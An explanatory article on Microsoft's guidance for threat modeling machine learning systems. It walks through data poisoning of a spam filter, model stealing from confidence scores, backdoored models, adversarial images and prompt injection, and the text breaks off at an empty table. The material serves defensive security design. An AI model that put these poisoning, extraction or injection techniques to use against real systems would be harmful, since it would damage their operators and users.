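# Microsoft's guidance on threat modeling for machine learning systems and their data

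## Threat modeling, Microsoft's development process and what a learned model adds

Threat modeling means examining a system's design to find what could go wrong, who could cause it and what to do about it. Software teams do it early, while the design is still easy to change. Microsoft wrote down its first method in 1999 and later required threat modeling for products with serious security or privacy risks. In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues extended the practice to machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from examples) in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*. Their guidance builds on the ordinary method and is hard to understand without it.

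### Four questions

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners and academics, reduces the practice to four questions. A team asks what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good enough job.

A team can answer the third question by reducing a risk, removing it by redesign, accepting it or passing it to someone else, according to Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*. Adam Shostack, who ran threat modeling at Microsoft in the 2000s, gives the example of a sign-up page that collects pictures of identity documents. The company would have to protect pictures it never uses again, so it is better off not collecting them.

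The fourth question is the hardest to answer. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues at Microsoft wrote in *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 article on their method, that nobody had a well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. A team can check that it drew the diagram and dealt with every threat on its list, but it can't check whether the list leaves out threats it never thought of.

### Data flow diagrams, trust boundaries and STRIDE

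Microsoft's teams usually answer the first question by drawing a data flow diagram. The diagram has four kinds of element: running programs (processes), places that hold data at rest (data stores), data moving between the other parts (data flows), and people and systems outside the team's control. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) reports that a typical diagram at the company had between 10 and 150 elements.

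The team draws dotted lines over these elements to mark the trust boundaries, where data or control passes between parts that the team trusts to different degrees, such as the public internet and a private network. The team may need to check or block whatever crosses a boundary.

Hernan and colleagues add some rules of thumb for spotting a bad diagram, and one of them matters a good deal for machine learning. Data has to come from somewhere, so every data store needs someone on the diagram who writes to it and someone who reads it. In their worked example, a sales database, the first sketch had no reader, and the customer had never mentioned one.

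For the second question, Microsoft's engineers use STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat. Kohnfelder and Garg proposed it in *The threats to our products* (1999), published in an internal journal. Shostack recalls in *20 Years of STRIDE* that outsiders could not read the paper for more than a decade. Hernan and colleagues tied each threat to the kinds of element where it tends to occur, which gives a team a grid to work through.

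| Threat | What the attacker does | Where a team looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretends to be someone or something else | Processes, outside parties |
| Tampering | Changes data without permission | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Repudiation | Acts, then plausibly denies it | Processes, outside parties |
| Information disclosure | Reads what they should not | Processes, data flows, data stores |
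| Denial of service | Makes the system unavailable | Processes, data flows, data stores |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | Processes |

The STRIDE categories overlap. For example, an attacker who gains an administrator's rights can then tamper with data. The Microsoft blog post *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the scheme is not a rigorous classification. This does little harm because the purpose is to find threats, and a threat recorded in the wrong category has still been found.

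Shostack traces the grid to an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities, drawn partly from a public catalogue and partly from Microsoft's security response records. The grid sums up what had gone wrong in conventional software by the mid-2000s. Shostack did not claim that it would apply everywhere and expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

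Threat modeling is part of the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), the set of security practices Microsoft requires for building software. The SDL grew out of the Trustworthy Computing initiative, which Microsoft launched in January 2002 as malicious software spread among home computers. Microsoft says the SDL became part of its normal development process in 2004.

*The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes six phases: requirements, design, implementation, verification, release, and support. Threat modeling belongs to the design phase, and its results guide the later phases. Reviewers look most closely at the code that blocks the worst threats, and testers focus on the same code. When asked to rank the parts of the lifecycle, the central security team's consensus was to put threat modeling first. Lipner and Howard present this ranking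 as the opinion of experienced staff. Bug counts could hardly settle the question, because they leave out the bugs that a good threat model prevents.

The SDL was becoming mandatory for software that handled personal or sensitive information, ran in organisations or connected to a network. This included email filters, but not necessarily stand-alone games for very young children.

### A spam filter as an example

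Suppose a company runs a spam filter built on machine learning. Systems like this, which score or sort things, still dominate industrial uses of AI, according to the OECD's summary of a US government taxonomy.

The filter's core is a model, a large set of numbers used to classify messages. Training adjusts those numbers until the model's answers fit a set of labelled examples. The company's engineers download a language model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further on a narrower body of data, in this case a public dataset of messages labelled "spam" or "legitimate". Every night they retrain it on the day's reports from users who pressed "spam" or "not spam". Open-source libraries do the arithmetic and unpack the attachments.

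Inference means running the trained model on a new message to get an answer. The company's mail server and some paying customers request it through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The answer includes a confidence score, a number for the strength of the model's prediction. SpamBayes, an older open-source filter, scored each message from 0 to 1. By default, it passed messages that scored 0.15 or less, marked those above 0.9 as spam and labelled the rest "unsure".

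The filter's data flow diagram has three processes: a collector that receives user reports, a training job that runs each night, and an API service that answers queries. It also has two data stores, one for training data and one for the finished model. Under the rule that data cannot come from thin air, the diagram must show the sources of the training data, which a hurried engineer might leave out. These are the users, the dataset's publisher, and the strangers who send the users mail, since a stranger's message becomes training data as soon as somebody reports it. Five trust boundaries follow.

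| Boundary | What crosses it | Who is on the far side |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | User reports, each with its message | Any mail user and, indirectly, anyone who writes to one |
| Public data | The labelled dataset | Its publisher and contributors |
| Downloads | The starting model and the libraries | Their makers and the sites that host them |
| Queries | Messages in, verdicts and confidence scores out | API customers, and the senders of the mail |
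| Release | The finished model, on its way from training to service | The company's own staff, with different rights on each side |

STRIDE can be applied to some of the ordinary parts of the system. The flow of user reports is open to tampering, disclosure and denial of service. An attacker could alter reports in transit, read the private mail inside them, or flood the collector so that the night's training runs without the reports. The users are open to spoofing and repudiation. An attacker could file reports from a stolen account, and a user who reported a rival's newsletter could later deny it. The API service is a process, so all six threats apply to it. The worst is probably elevation of privilege, where a malformed attachment exploits a bug in a library and runs the attacker's code on the server.

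Security engineers have had standard defenses against all of these threats for decades. They encrypt the connection, require a login, keep a log that users cannot edit, cap the number of requests and patch the library. Suppose the team does all of this well.

### Harm through a permitted channel

Attackers can still corrupt the spam filter by giving it false feedback. Bursztein of Google reported in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that spammers regularly tried to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Gmail faced at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. An account that files such a report is using the button as designed. Encryption protects the report in transit and logging records it accurately, but neither detects that it is false.

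An attacker may not even need an account. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes in 2008 by nothing more than sending it email. SpamBayes learned a score for each word from how often the word turned up in each kind of mail. If a share *p* of the spam in the training set contains the word, and a share *q* of the legitimate mail, the raw score is

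$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

In one example, a spam filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "meeting" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is about 0.09, low enough to be evidence that a message is legitimate. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing "meeting", and the filter trains on them as spam. The score rises to about 0.52, and the word is no longer evidence that a message is legitimate.

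Nelson and colleagues did this to a whole vocabulary at once, with messages that contained an entire English dictionary or the 90,000 most common words from online discussion groups. With 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000, SpamBayes classified so many legitimate messages as "spam" or "unsure" that most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter. Every label in these experiments was correct, including those on the attack messages, which were spam and were labeled as spam.

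The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the messages were enormous. When they made up 2% of the mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine messages combined, and a team that looked at message length would have noticed. SpamBayes also counted words, which a fine-tuned language model does not do. But attackers can still supply training data to newer systems. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes an attack on language models that learn from user feedback, in which about 100 poisoned samples were enough for a statistically significant effect. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, and adding ordinary feedback did little to dilute them. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), the attacker works entirely through public voting or ranking, without accessing the company's systems.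 *WAPP* (2026) deals with the same exposure in web firewalls that learn their rules from live traffic.

An attacker can also use a second route, queries, without touching the training data. In experiments reported in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025), spam got past filters built on language models when the message began with distracting text. This attack is limited because a person who opens a message that begins with nonsense will probably delete it. Still, sending an email is an ordinary, permitted action. So is calling the API with a valid key and recording the confidence scores, which a customer could use to train a copy of the filter.

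In *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, the catalogue of attacks around which Microsoft organised its guidance, Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019) asked whether each of eleven deliberate attacks breaks a traditional rule about access. Seven do not, including data poisoning (tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves), small changes to an input that cause a wrong answer, and copying a model by querying it. They wrote that in these cases, technologically, "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system". The other four, such as swapping a model for a sabotaged one during download, do break a rule, and an ordinary review has a fair chance of catching them.

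The other difficulty is that the filter's behaviour depends on its training data as well as its code. Engineers write the behaviour of conventional software into the code, so the SDL's scanning tools and code reviews inspect the place where a fault would be. In the filter, the same training code yields a good model on Monday and a useless one on Tuesday if Tuesday's reports are bad, and a reviewer who read every line would find no bug. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) says that threat modeling developed around deterministic software with known code paths.

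STRIDE can still cover poisoning. Kohnfelder and Garg's examples of tampering are mostly unauthorised changes, which a user's report is not, but they also include causing a trusted party to modify data improperly. An analyst who already had poisoning in mind could classify it as tampering, but one who did not would see an encrypted flow and an authenticated user and mark both as secure. The underlying problem is that a valid report can still be unfit to train on. Shostack came close to this in a 2008 list of open research questions, where he noted that data that has passed a check is trustworthy for some set of purposes and that engineers had no good way to record which.

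Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, the company's current instructions for the SDL, covers some of this. It lists models and training data among the assets a team might need to protect, and tells teams to challenge the assumption that all authenticated users mean well. It also warns that STRIDE may miss flaws that only "thinking like an attacker" will catch. That advice is enough only for a team with someone who can think like an experienced attacker, and Shostack's evidence suggests that most teams have no one who can. Many of Microsoft's engineers found the advice meaningless, and Shostack compared it to telling a security expert to think like a professional chef. An engineer who has never heard of data poisoning probably needs a more specific question, such as who can contribute to the data the model trains on. The 2019 guidance includes that question almost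 word for word.

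## What Microsoft's 2019 guidance asks and why

The question of who can contribute to the training data is one of about fifty in the 2019 guidance. Andrew Marshall, Jugal Parikh, Emre Kiciman and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar wrote the document for a working group of AETHER, Microsoft's internal committee on AI and ethics in engineering and research, and intended it for security design reviews. It covers products built around machine learning, such as the spam filter, and products that merely depend on it, such as a help-desk program that sends each incoming ticket to the filter's API.

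### Why the authors wrote it

Nine months earlier, Microsoft (2019) had announced *Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft*, a paper for heads of security engineering across the industry. Two of its findings, which Microsoft summarised at the time, underlie much of the guidance. The first is that models are largely unable to distinguish malicious input from unusual but harmless data. The second is that when anyone can contribute to a public dataset, an attacker can add false entries without breaking in. Those entries become trusted data if they are correctly formatted and there are enough of them.

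The people who had to act on the guidance rarely knew enough to do it alone. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling for Adversarial ML* (2020), a podcast interview, Marshall described security engineers with 15 years' experience who most likely had no familiarity with data science. A colleague called people with both skills "platinum unicorns". The guidance was intended to let security engineers and data scientists work through a design together without learning each other's jobs. Both groups read the questions, and the data scientists then turn to a catalogue of threats and defenses.

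They also needed to use the same words for the same attacks. Microsoft complained in its launch announcement, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems*, that hundreds of research papers used inconsistent vocabulary. The guidance therefore takes its threats from *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, which Microsoft developed with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

Microsoft had a practical reason to offer questions instead of rules. Marshall's team owned the SDL and tried not to add a requirement until engineers could meet it by running a tool and fixing the errors. Marshall said in the interview that detections for attacks on machine learning were "very primitive, if they exist at all", and each team had to design its own defenses. Marshall wanted protection that was on by default, like the safeguards that Microsoft's Visual Studio builds into the programs it compiles.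 Until that existed, a guide to a good discussion was probably the most useful thing the company could offer.

### Assume the data is already bad

More than half of the questions come under one instruction, which is to assume that someone has poisoned the training data and compromised its supplier. Marshall and colleagues ask whether the connection to a data supplier is secure, as an ordinary reviewer would, but also whether the supplier has a way to tell its customers about a break-in. They called poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time because it had no standard detections or defenses and because so many teams trained on unvetted public data.

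The guidance gives the example of a company that trains a model on oil futures data from a well-known website. An attacker breaks into the website and changes the data, and the company trains on it as usual. Marshall said in 2020 that something similar had happened to a Microsoft customer. The customer combined feeds from several trading firms over a secure channel and used the model to decide where to drill and which way to bet on the market. One firm was unknowingly sending contaminated data, and the customer made bad decisions as a result.

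Marshall gave no names or figures and was vague about the commodity ("let's just say it was oil"). Nobody had established who the attacker was, or whether the attacker knew that anyone was training a model on the data. The case shows that bad data can arrive over a secure connection from an honest supplier, but it is weak evidence of how often people poison models on purpose.

Other questions under this instruction cover detecting bad data and recovering from it. A team should know what its normal data looks like so that it can recognise a change. It should also be able to trace a bad entry to when it came in, quarantine it, and either retrain the model or go back to an older one. One of the questions is "How would you attack your sources of training data to harm a competitor?" Supplying a target and a motive makes the old advice to think like an attacker much easier to follow.

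A few of the questions are of little use in a meeting. For example, Marshall and colleagues ask whether the team knows that its training algorithms are resilient to adversarial inputs "on a mathematical level", and most product teams in 2019 could only have answered no.

### Harm to customers, and the people on either side of the product

Microsoft next tells teams to identify any way the model or product could hurt customers, online or physically. If someone could twist a scenario to harm users physically or psychologically, the team should treat it as a catastrophic risk to the product. So teams ask what trolling would look like and how someone might trick the service into shutting out legitimate users.

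In one example from Microsoft's guidance, trolls use a word in a way that teaches an AI moderator to ban it, and the moderator then bans people whose names match the word. An engineer checking for denial of service would normally look for a flood of traffic, but in this case the service keeps running and denies access to legitimate users.

The remaining questions concern dependencies, which the guidance defines more broadly than most engineers would. They include open-source libraries, data providers, ready-made models, companies that train models for others, and customers who build their own product on top of the service. Marshall and colleagues worried about access that is authenticated but "inappropriate", and admitted that "there's a gray area here". In their example, a partner with legitimate access to a facial recognition API puts an app in front of it for making deepfakes, which are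 fake images or videos of real people. A data flow diagram that stopped at the partner would leave out the app's users. The guidance also asks teams to collect news stories about attacks on similar products, since many attacks transfer from one type of model to another.

### Seven questions for the spam filter

Suppose two security engineers and a data scientist take seven of these questions to the spam filter, with the standard defenses already in place.

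The questions in Microsoft's guidance start with who can contribute to the training data. For a spam filter trained on user reports, the contributors include users with accounts and the strangers whose messages they report, including the spammers the filter is meant to stop.

Next they ask how they would know if the data were poisoned. The system now alerts them when the nightly training job fails, but training on false reports doesn't make the job fail. They decide to count each day's reports by type and by account, and to record the length of the messages. The counts would reveal a surge of "not spam" reports like those against Gmail, and the lengths would reveal enormous dictionary messages like those that defeated SpamBayes. These checks would catch at least a careless attacker.

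The team couldn't go back to a clean model, because each night's model overwrites the last. They could easily keep a month of old models, but they would also have to know which night the trouble began. For that, they would need a record of each training example's date and the account it came from. The filter has no such record, which is called data provenance.

The question about raw confidence scores takes longer, because the security engineers don't see why a number could matter. The data scientist explains with a simpler filter, one that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. If *p* is the model's probability that the message is spam, then

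$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word *i* appears and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the weight of that word, and *b* is a starting value. A customer who submits an empty message learns *b*. One who submits a message containing only word *i* learns $b + w_i$, and subtracts to get the weight. If the filter knows 10,000 words, 10,001 queries reveal the whole model. Marshall and colleagues call this equation solving.

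The company's fine-tuned language model is far too complicated for that. But a customer could still record many of its answers, train an imitation on them, and test spam against the imitation without the company seeing the attempts. Marshall and colleagues recommend rounding the scores, since most honest callers don't need several decimal places. However, a customer who used SpamBayes's default cut-off of 0.15 could not apply it to a score rounded to one decimal place. The team might do better to return "spam", "unsure" or "legitimate" instead of a number.

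The team next considers what it would take to make the service turn away legitimate users. For a spam filter, that would be hiding mail people need. Someone who wanted a clinic's appointment letters to go unread could send out spam full of the clinic's name and usual phrases, and let users report it. The team can't rule this out, so it changes the product. The model's classification alone will never be enough to hide mail from a sender the user has written to before.

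A customer with a valid key might put another service in front of the filter, where bulk mailers could paste in a draft and rewrite it until it passes. The engineers check the contract and find that it doesn't prohibit this. They also find that nobody has ever revoked a key quickly or knows how to.

Last, the team asks why it trusts the language model it downloaded. The reason is that many other people had downloaded it. The engineers can check that the file is identical to the one its maker published, but that check doesn't show how the maker trained the model, so they record this as a risk they accept.

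None of these problems came up when the team applied STRIDE to the ordinary parts of the system. Most are easy to fix once someone notices them. The team can clearly describe but not solve the problems posed by the downloaded model and by an attacker who poisons the data slowly enough to stay below the daily counts.

### The eleven threats

The second half of the guidance catalogues eleven threats and is written mainly for data scientists. Each entry has a description, some defenses, a severity rating and a "traditional parallel", a conventional attack that resembles the threat. Two of the threats have variants with different severity ratings.

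| Threat | What the attacker does | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial perturbation, for a chosen wrong answer | Makes a small change to an input to get the answer they want | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1. Adversarial perturbation, for any wrong answer or lower confidence | Makes the model less accurate or less sure | Temporary denial of service | Important |
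| 2. Data poisoning, targeted | Tampers with training data so that the model gets particular cases wrong | An infected machine where the attacker stays hidden | Critical |
| 2. Data poisoning, indiscriminate | Spoils the training data in general | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important |
| 3. Model inversion | Reconstructs private training data from the model's outputs | Targeted, covert information disclosure | Important; Critical for sensitive or personal data |
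| 4. Membership inference | Works out whether a given record was in the training data | Data privacy | None |
| 5. Model stealing | Copies a model by querying it | "Read-only tampering" or high-value information disclosure | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise Moderate |
| 6. Neural net reprogramming | Uses crafted queries to give a model a task its maker never intended | None; an abuse case | Important to Critical |
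| 7. Adversarial examples in the physical world | Misleads a model through a real object, such as a stop sign lit in a certain colour | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| 8. Malicious provider who recovers training data | Supplies an algorithm that leaks the customer's training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data, otherwise Moderate |
| 9. Attack on the supply chain | Sabotages a public model that others build on | An app store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical |
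| 10. Backdoored model | Trains a model for a customer and hides behaviour in it that a chosen trigger sets off | Compromised software update mechanism | Critical |
| 11. Exploiting software dependencies | Uses an ordinary bug in the software around the model | Compromised open-source library | Up to Critical |

Model inversion is the least obvious of these. An attacker with access to a facial recognition model picks a name and submits an image, and the model returns its confidence that the image shows that person. The attacker then alters the image and keeps the changes that raise the confidence. After many repetitions, the image may resemble the person's face in the training data.

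Marshall and colleagues put ordinary software bugs on the list because the software underneath a model was still easier to attack than the model itself. Neglecting the SDL's usual requirements would make the other defenses pointless.

The guidance introduces the defenses as steps "in use today" to protect Microsoft's products. Some sound like working practice, such as a minimum time between calls to the API, a daily check for shifts in the training data, and training sensitive models in-house. Many others are summaries of academic papers, and it isn't clear from the guidance which of these Microsoft had used.

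For two of the threats, Marshall and colleagues offered no finished solution and acknowledged that Microsoft was not ready to provide one. Against membership inference, research papers pointed to differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much effect on the result. The guidance called this "still a nascent field at Microsoft". Against a malicious provider, the papers pointed to homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on data without decrypting it, so that the provider never sees the records. The guidance described this as an area "with little current investment". Marshall and colleagues recommended research on both techniques, including whether they would work in practice.

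### From a finding to a priority

Microsoft's engineers once decided which flaws to fix first by scoring each one from 1 to 10 on five scales and averaging the scores. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, illustrated the problem with this method using an invented developer and tester who score the same flaw in a web page. The developer's average is 3.8 and the tester's is 10. If the developer had found the flaw first, the product might well have shipped with it.

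Microsoft replaced the scores with a bug bar, a table that assigns a severity to each type of flaw. An engineer picks the STRIDE category, notes whether the flaw is on a server or a user's machine, and adds a few facts, such as whether the attacker needs an account and how long the damage lasts. The table then gives the severity. In Sullivan's version, a team could raise the severity but not lower it. Microsoft's current instructions, *Establish security standards, metrics, and governance*, tell companies to set severity thresholds early and hold their engineers to them.

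The traditional parallels seem meant to link the guidance to the table in Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)*. Marshall and colleagues don't explain the parallels, but the wording is nearly the same. Under the bug bar, a flaw is Important if it lets a logged-in user persistently knock out a "high value asset", such as the server that handles a company's logins. Marshall and colleagues give indiscriminate poisoning almost exactly this parallel and the same rating. Someone on call who has never seen a poisoned dataset can then treat it with about the same urgency as an attack on the login server.

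The severity ratings often match Microsoft's ordinary bug bar less closely. On the bug bar, a flaw that lets a remote attacker gain extra rights on a server is Critical if the attacker is anonymous, but only Important if the attacker is logged in. Marshall and colleagues rate the corresponding perturbation attacks Critical either way, although many callers of a model's API have accounts. They also rate the attacks they compare to temporary denial of service Important, while the bug bar would usually make them Moderate or Low. They evidently used their own judgement and tended to rate attacks as more severe than the bug bar would.

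Some of the parallels hardly work. "Read-only tampering" is a contradiction, and that entry ends with a question mark. The guidance compares a coloured light on a stop sign to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs of their choice on someone else's computer, but the light causes only one wrong decision by one car. For neural net reprogramming, the guidance offers no parallel and notes that staff would probably just disable the offender's account.

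Marshall and colleagues gave membership inference no security severity rating because they considered it a privacy issue for the privacy team to handle. They reasoned that the attacker learns that a record was in the training data without seeing the data. That distinction is fair for many datasets, but if all of a model's training data came from patients of an addiction clinic, knowing that someone's record was in it is as bad as reading part of the record.

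Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) also published a companion bug bar for the people who handle reported flaws. It covers only deliberate attacks, although the taxonomy behind it also includes accidental failures. Using the 2019 ratings, the spam filter's team would rank the attack on the clinic's letters first, because it is targeted poisoning, which is rated Critical. They would rank the exact confidence scores below it, because the scores expose the model to stealing, which is rated Important for a security-sensitive model such as a spam filter.

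### The 2023 severity classification

The companion bug bar no longer lists severities and refers readers to a newer scheme. Microsoft's Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, introduced that scheme in 2023 with Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. It sorts attacks into three categories by what the attacker affects:

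- Inference manipulation changes the model's answer to a particular request and leaves the model as it was.
- Model manipulation interferes with training, through the data, the code or the settings.
- Inferential information disclosure means deducing something from the model's answers, whether about its training data, its design or another user's input.

Conventional attacks on a model still fit the old threat categories. Copying the model file from a badly configured storage account is information disclosure, and altering the stored file is tampering.

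The new scheme also includes prompt injection, an attack missing from the 2019 list, which Microsoft first called command injection. An attacker places instructions in a language model's input, and the model follows them. The closest attack on the 2019 list was neural net reprogramming, in which the attacker was the person using the model. With prompt injection, the instructions may be in a document or email that an innocent user asks the model to read.

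In a later version of the table, Microsoft rates an attack's severity by the harm to other users or by how confidential the exposed material is, and much less by the attack's name.

| Attack | 2019 guidance | Later classification |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbing an input | Critical or Important, depending on the kind of error | Critical if it exposes another user's data or acts on their behalf with no click from them; Important if they must click |
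| Stealing a model | Important or Moderate | Critical, Important or Low, by how confidential the model is |
| Reconstructing training data | Critical or Important | Important, Moderate or Low, by how confidential the data is |
| Membership inference | None; left to the privacy team | Moderate or Low |

Membership inference has thus become a minor security matter. Stealing a confidential model is now at the top of the scale, above reconstructing the confidential records it was trained on, whereas in 2019 reconstruction ranked higher.

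The 2023 scheme also requires more proof. An attack that affects only the attacker is out of scope. Poisoning counts only if someone can demonstrate an effect on the finished model, and a perturbation must produce wrong answers consistently and have a security impact. These rules are sensible for staff who receive reports about products already in use, but they would work poorly in a design review. The spam filter's missing provenance records would not count as a flaw because nobody has poisoned the filter yet, even though record-keeping needs to start before someone does.

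The ratings also affected how much outside researchers could earn. At one point Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for a Critical flaw in Copilot, its AI assistant, in any of the three categories, and nothing for a Moderate or Low one. Under those terms and the later ratings, a researcher who showed that Copilot revealed whose confidential records were in its training data would have received nothing.

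## The view that ordinary threat modeling covers machine learning if it starts early

Adam Shostack, who had left Microsoft by then, responded to the guidance in *Threat Modeling Thursday*, a January 2020 post on the Shostack + Friends Blog. Shostack was glad that Microsoft was still investing in threat modeling and sympathised with the authors, having learned from conversations with OpenAI how hard it was to list what could go wrong with a model. But much of the document seemed to Shostack to refine two steps that Microsoft's engineers already knew, drawing the system and listing the threats. He thought it would have worked better with drawings and questions a team could ask at the start of a project.

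### Drawing the training data

Marshall and colleagues ask whether a team trains on input from users. Shostack suggested restating questions like this as an instruction to draw a data flow diagram that includes the training data. An engineer who follows it has to show who writes to the training store, which answers the question without anyone having to ask it. Marshall and colleagues come close to giving this instruction when they tell teams that the scope of a threat model includes training data stores and the systems hosting them.

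These questions come under the heading "Changing the way you view Trust Boundaries", but Shostack didn't see how they would change anyone's view, because an outside data source was always on the far side of a trust boundary. The advice seemed to him to mean that teams should keep track of all their boundaries, including the ones around training data.

The view that ordinary threat modeling covers machine learning if it starts early is easier to defend if it refers to what happens at a trust boundary. Marshall and colleagues want the team to distrust the data crossing that boundary even when the connection is encrypted and the sender has logged in. The boundary stays in the same place on the diagram, but the team has more to do there.

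Shostack's restatement also works better for some questions than for others. A diagram shows where data comes from, but not whether the team could go back to last month's model or how they would notice wrong answers that cause no error. The spam filter's diagram showed confidence scores going to API customers, but it didn't show why that mattered.

### The X-ray example

Shostack's best argument for diagrams concerns the first attack in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*. An attacker adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model that had classified the scan as normal classifies it as abnormal. Siva Kumar and colleagues wrote that the attack requires no special privileges, because the attacker can work out the noise offline and then submit the image as a legitimate user would.

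Shostack sketched the system this seemed to describe, in which a clinic keeps its images in a data store. An attacker might obtain a copy of an X-ray, perhaps because the patient posted the original medical file on Instagram, and add noise to it at leisure. But to affect the diagnosis, the attacker has to put the altered image back into the clinical store, which requires permission to write to it. Shostack also regarded altering the image as tampering, a traditional kind of misuse, although the taxonomy's table lists the attack as violating no traditional rule about access.

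Bram van Ginneken, a professor of medical image analysis at Radboud University, made a similar point in the Communications of the ACM article *The Upside of Adversarial Attacks*. Hospitals protect the integrity of stored images, for instance with hash codes, short fingerprints that change if the file does. He thought the attack would be serious only if it happened inside the scanner, which was unlikely.

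Tampering with medical images before they are stored may be more likely than it seems. *CT-GAN* (2019) describes a security test at a hospital in which researchers covertly connected an intercepting device to a CT scanner. They also built software that could add signs of lung cancer to a scan or remove them. Such a device can access images before the hospital stores them. This still supports using diagrams, because the connection between scanner and storage is a data flow, and teams using STRIDE check data flows for tampering.

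However, Siva Kumar and colleagues are right about another system. Samuel Finlayson, who had demonstrated attacks of this kind on medical images, discussed the attacker's motives in *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019). The attacker might be a doctor or hospital sending images to an insurer to get a claim approved. They already have the image, and the insurer expects them to submit it. Noise that turns a normal scan into an abnormal one could then be worth money.

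Finlayson called this version hypothetical, having found no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals in 2019. But insurers already used machine learning for first decisions on claims, and some providers tried different billing codes to see which ones paid. Finlayson doubted that many providers would send an outright fake, but they might be comfortable rotating an image or choosing the most favourable of several scans.

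An attacker would have to break in to the clinic's systems to use the altered image, but a customer of the insurer could use the same image without a break-in. An engineer who sees the attack on a list, with no description of the system, can't tell which case applies and may work on the wrong defense. The clinic should first check who can write to its image store, but that check wouldn't help the insurer.

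Marshall and colleagues list eleven threats but never draw a system to show where the attackers would be, though they could reply that they were supplementing a process in which engineers already drew diagrams. Shostack suggested that defining "misuse" and "traditional notions" precisely would also have cleared up the confusion.

### Early conversations and late reviews

Each list in the guidance is headed "Questions to Ask in a Security Review". Shostack worried that readers would picture a security adviser arriving just before the product goes live. *Threat Model Thursday*, an earlier post on the same blog, says such late reviews tend to go badly because the team has already made its big decisions. The reviewer asks "why" and "did you", and the engineers spend the meeting defending trade-offs they seldom wrote down. When the same people meet at a whiteboard early on, they ask "what if"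 and can still change the design.

Shostack's remedy was to put the questions in the future tense, so "Are you training from user-supplied inputs?" becomes "Will you be training from user-supplied inputs?" Shostack also added a question about what the team will do to bring in each new data source.

Timing matters a lot for some of the questions and hardly at all for others. The spam filter's team can start rounding its confidence scores at any time, but it may never be able to reconstruct missing provenance records for the examples it already has.

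Marshall and colleagues did write the guidance for security design reviews, and the SDL puts threat modeling in the design phase. The present tense also suits a product already running. The spam filter trains every night on mail that nobody had seen when the team designed it, so discussing poisoning early would not be enough unless the team kept returning to it.

### Bias

Shostack counted three questions about trolling or bad publicity among the eight about harm to customers, and called the set "very Tay-focused". Tay was a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. It learned partly from its conversations with users and soon produced racist and sexist messages. One of the three questions mentions biased data, but only data "such as from trolls".

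Shostack was surprised to find so little else on bias, since Microsoft's earlier paper for heads of security engineering had listed it as one of five engineering challenges. Even without an attacker, facial recognition may work less well for some races, and software that screens job applications may mark people down for their names.

Among the taxonomy's accidental failures, the closest entry to bias is distributional shift, where a system can't adapt to conditions unlike those in its tests. Shostack considered this a poor prompt for thinking about bias, because a model can also learn bias from representative data. If a company used to favour men and trains a hiring model on an accurate record of whom it hired, the model may favour men without any distributional shift.

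Shostack acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with bias at another point before release, but thought some repetition would help. Marshall and colleagues included membership inference in the guidance "because the domains overlap", even though they left it to the privacy team, and they could have treated bias the same way.

Johann Rehberger, who tests the security of computer systems by attacking them, later proposed a question to fill the gap. Security teams often plan on the assumption that an attacker is already inside the network. In Embrace The Red's *Assuming Bias and Responsible AI*, he applied the same approach to bias in models: "Your model has biases. What are you going to do about it?" One answer is that a system making critical decisions should not depend on a model alone.

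### The Husky AI exercise

Rehberger had already tried ordinary threat modeling on a small machine learning system in September 2020 and published the results in Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*. The system, Husky AI, predicted whether a picture showed a husky. Rehberger collected training images through Bing, trained the model in a Jupyter notebook (a document that holds code and its results), saved it to a file and put it behind a public API.

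Rehberger drew the system in Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which automatically generated a list of 96 possible threats. Many were repetitive, and Rehberger noted that engineers often complain about the tool's noise. Still, the list included issues that a person might not think of every time. Rehberger then brainstormed with STRIDE, aiming for at least one threat in each category for every asset, and wrote up 19 significant threats. Nine threats, including one that Rehberger added later, went onto a short list of attacks to try.

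Several of the 19 had weak defenses or none.

| Threat | STRIDE category | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
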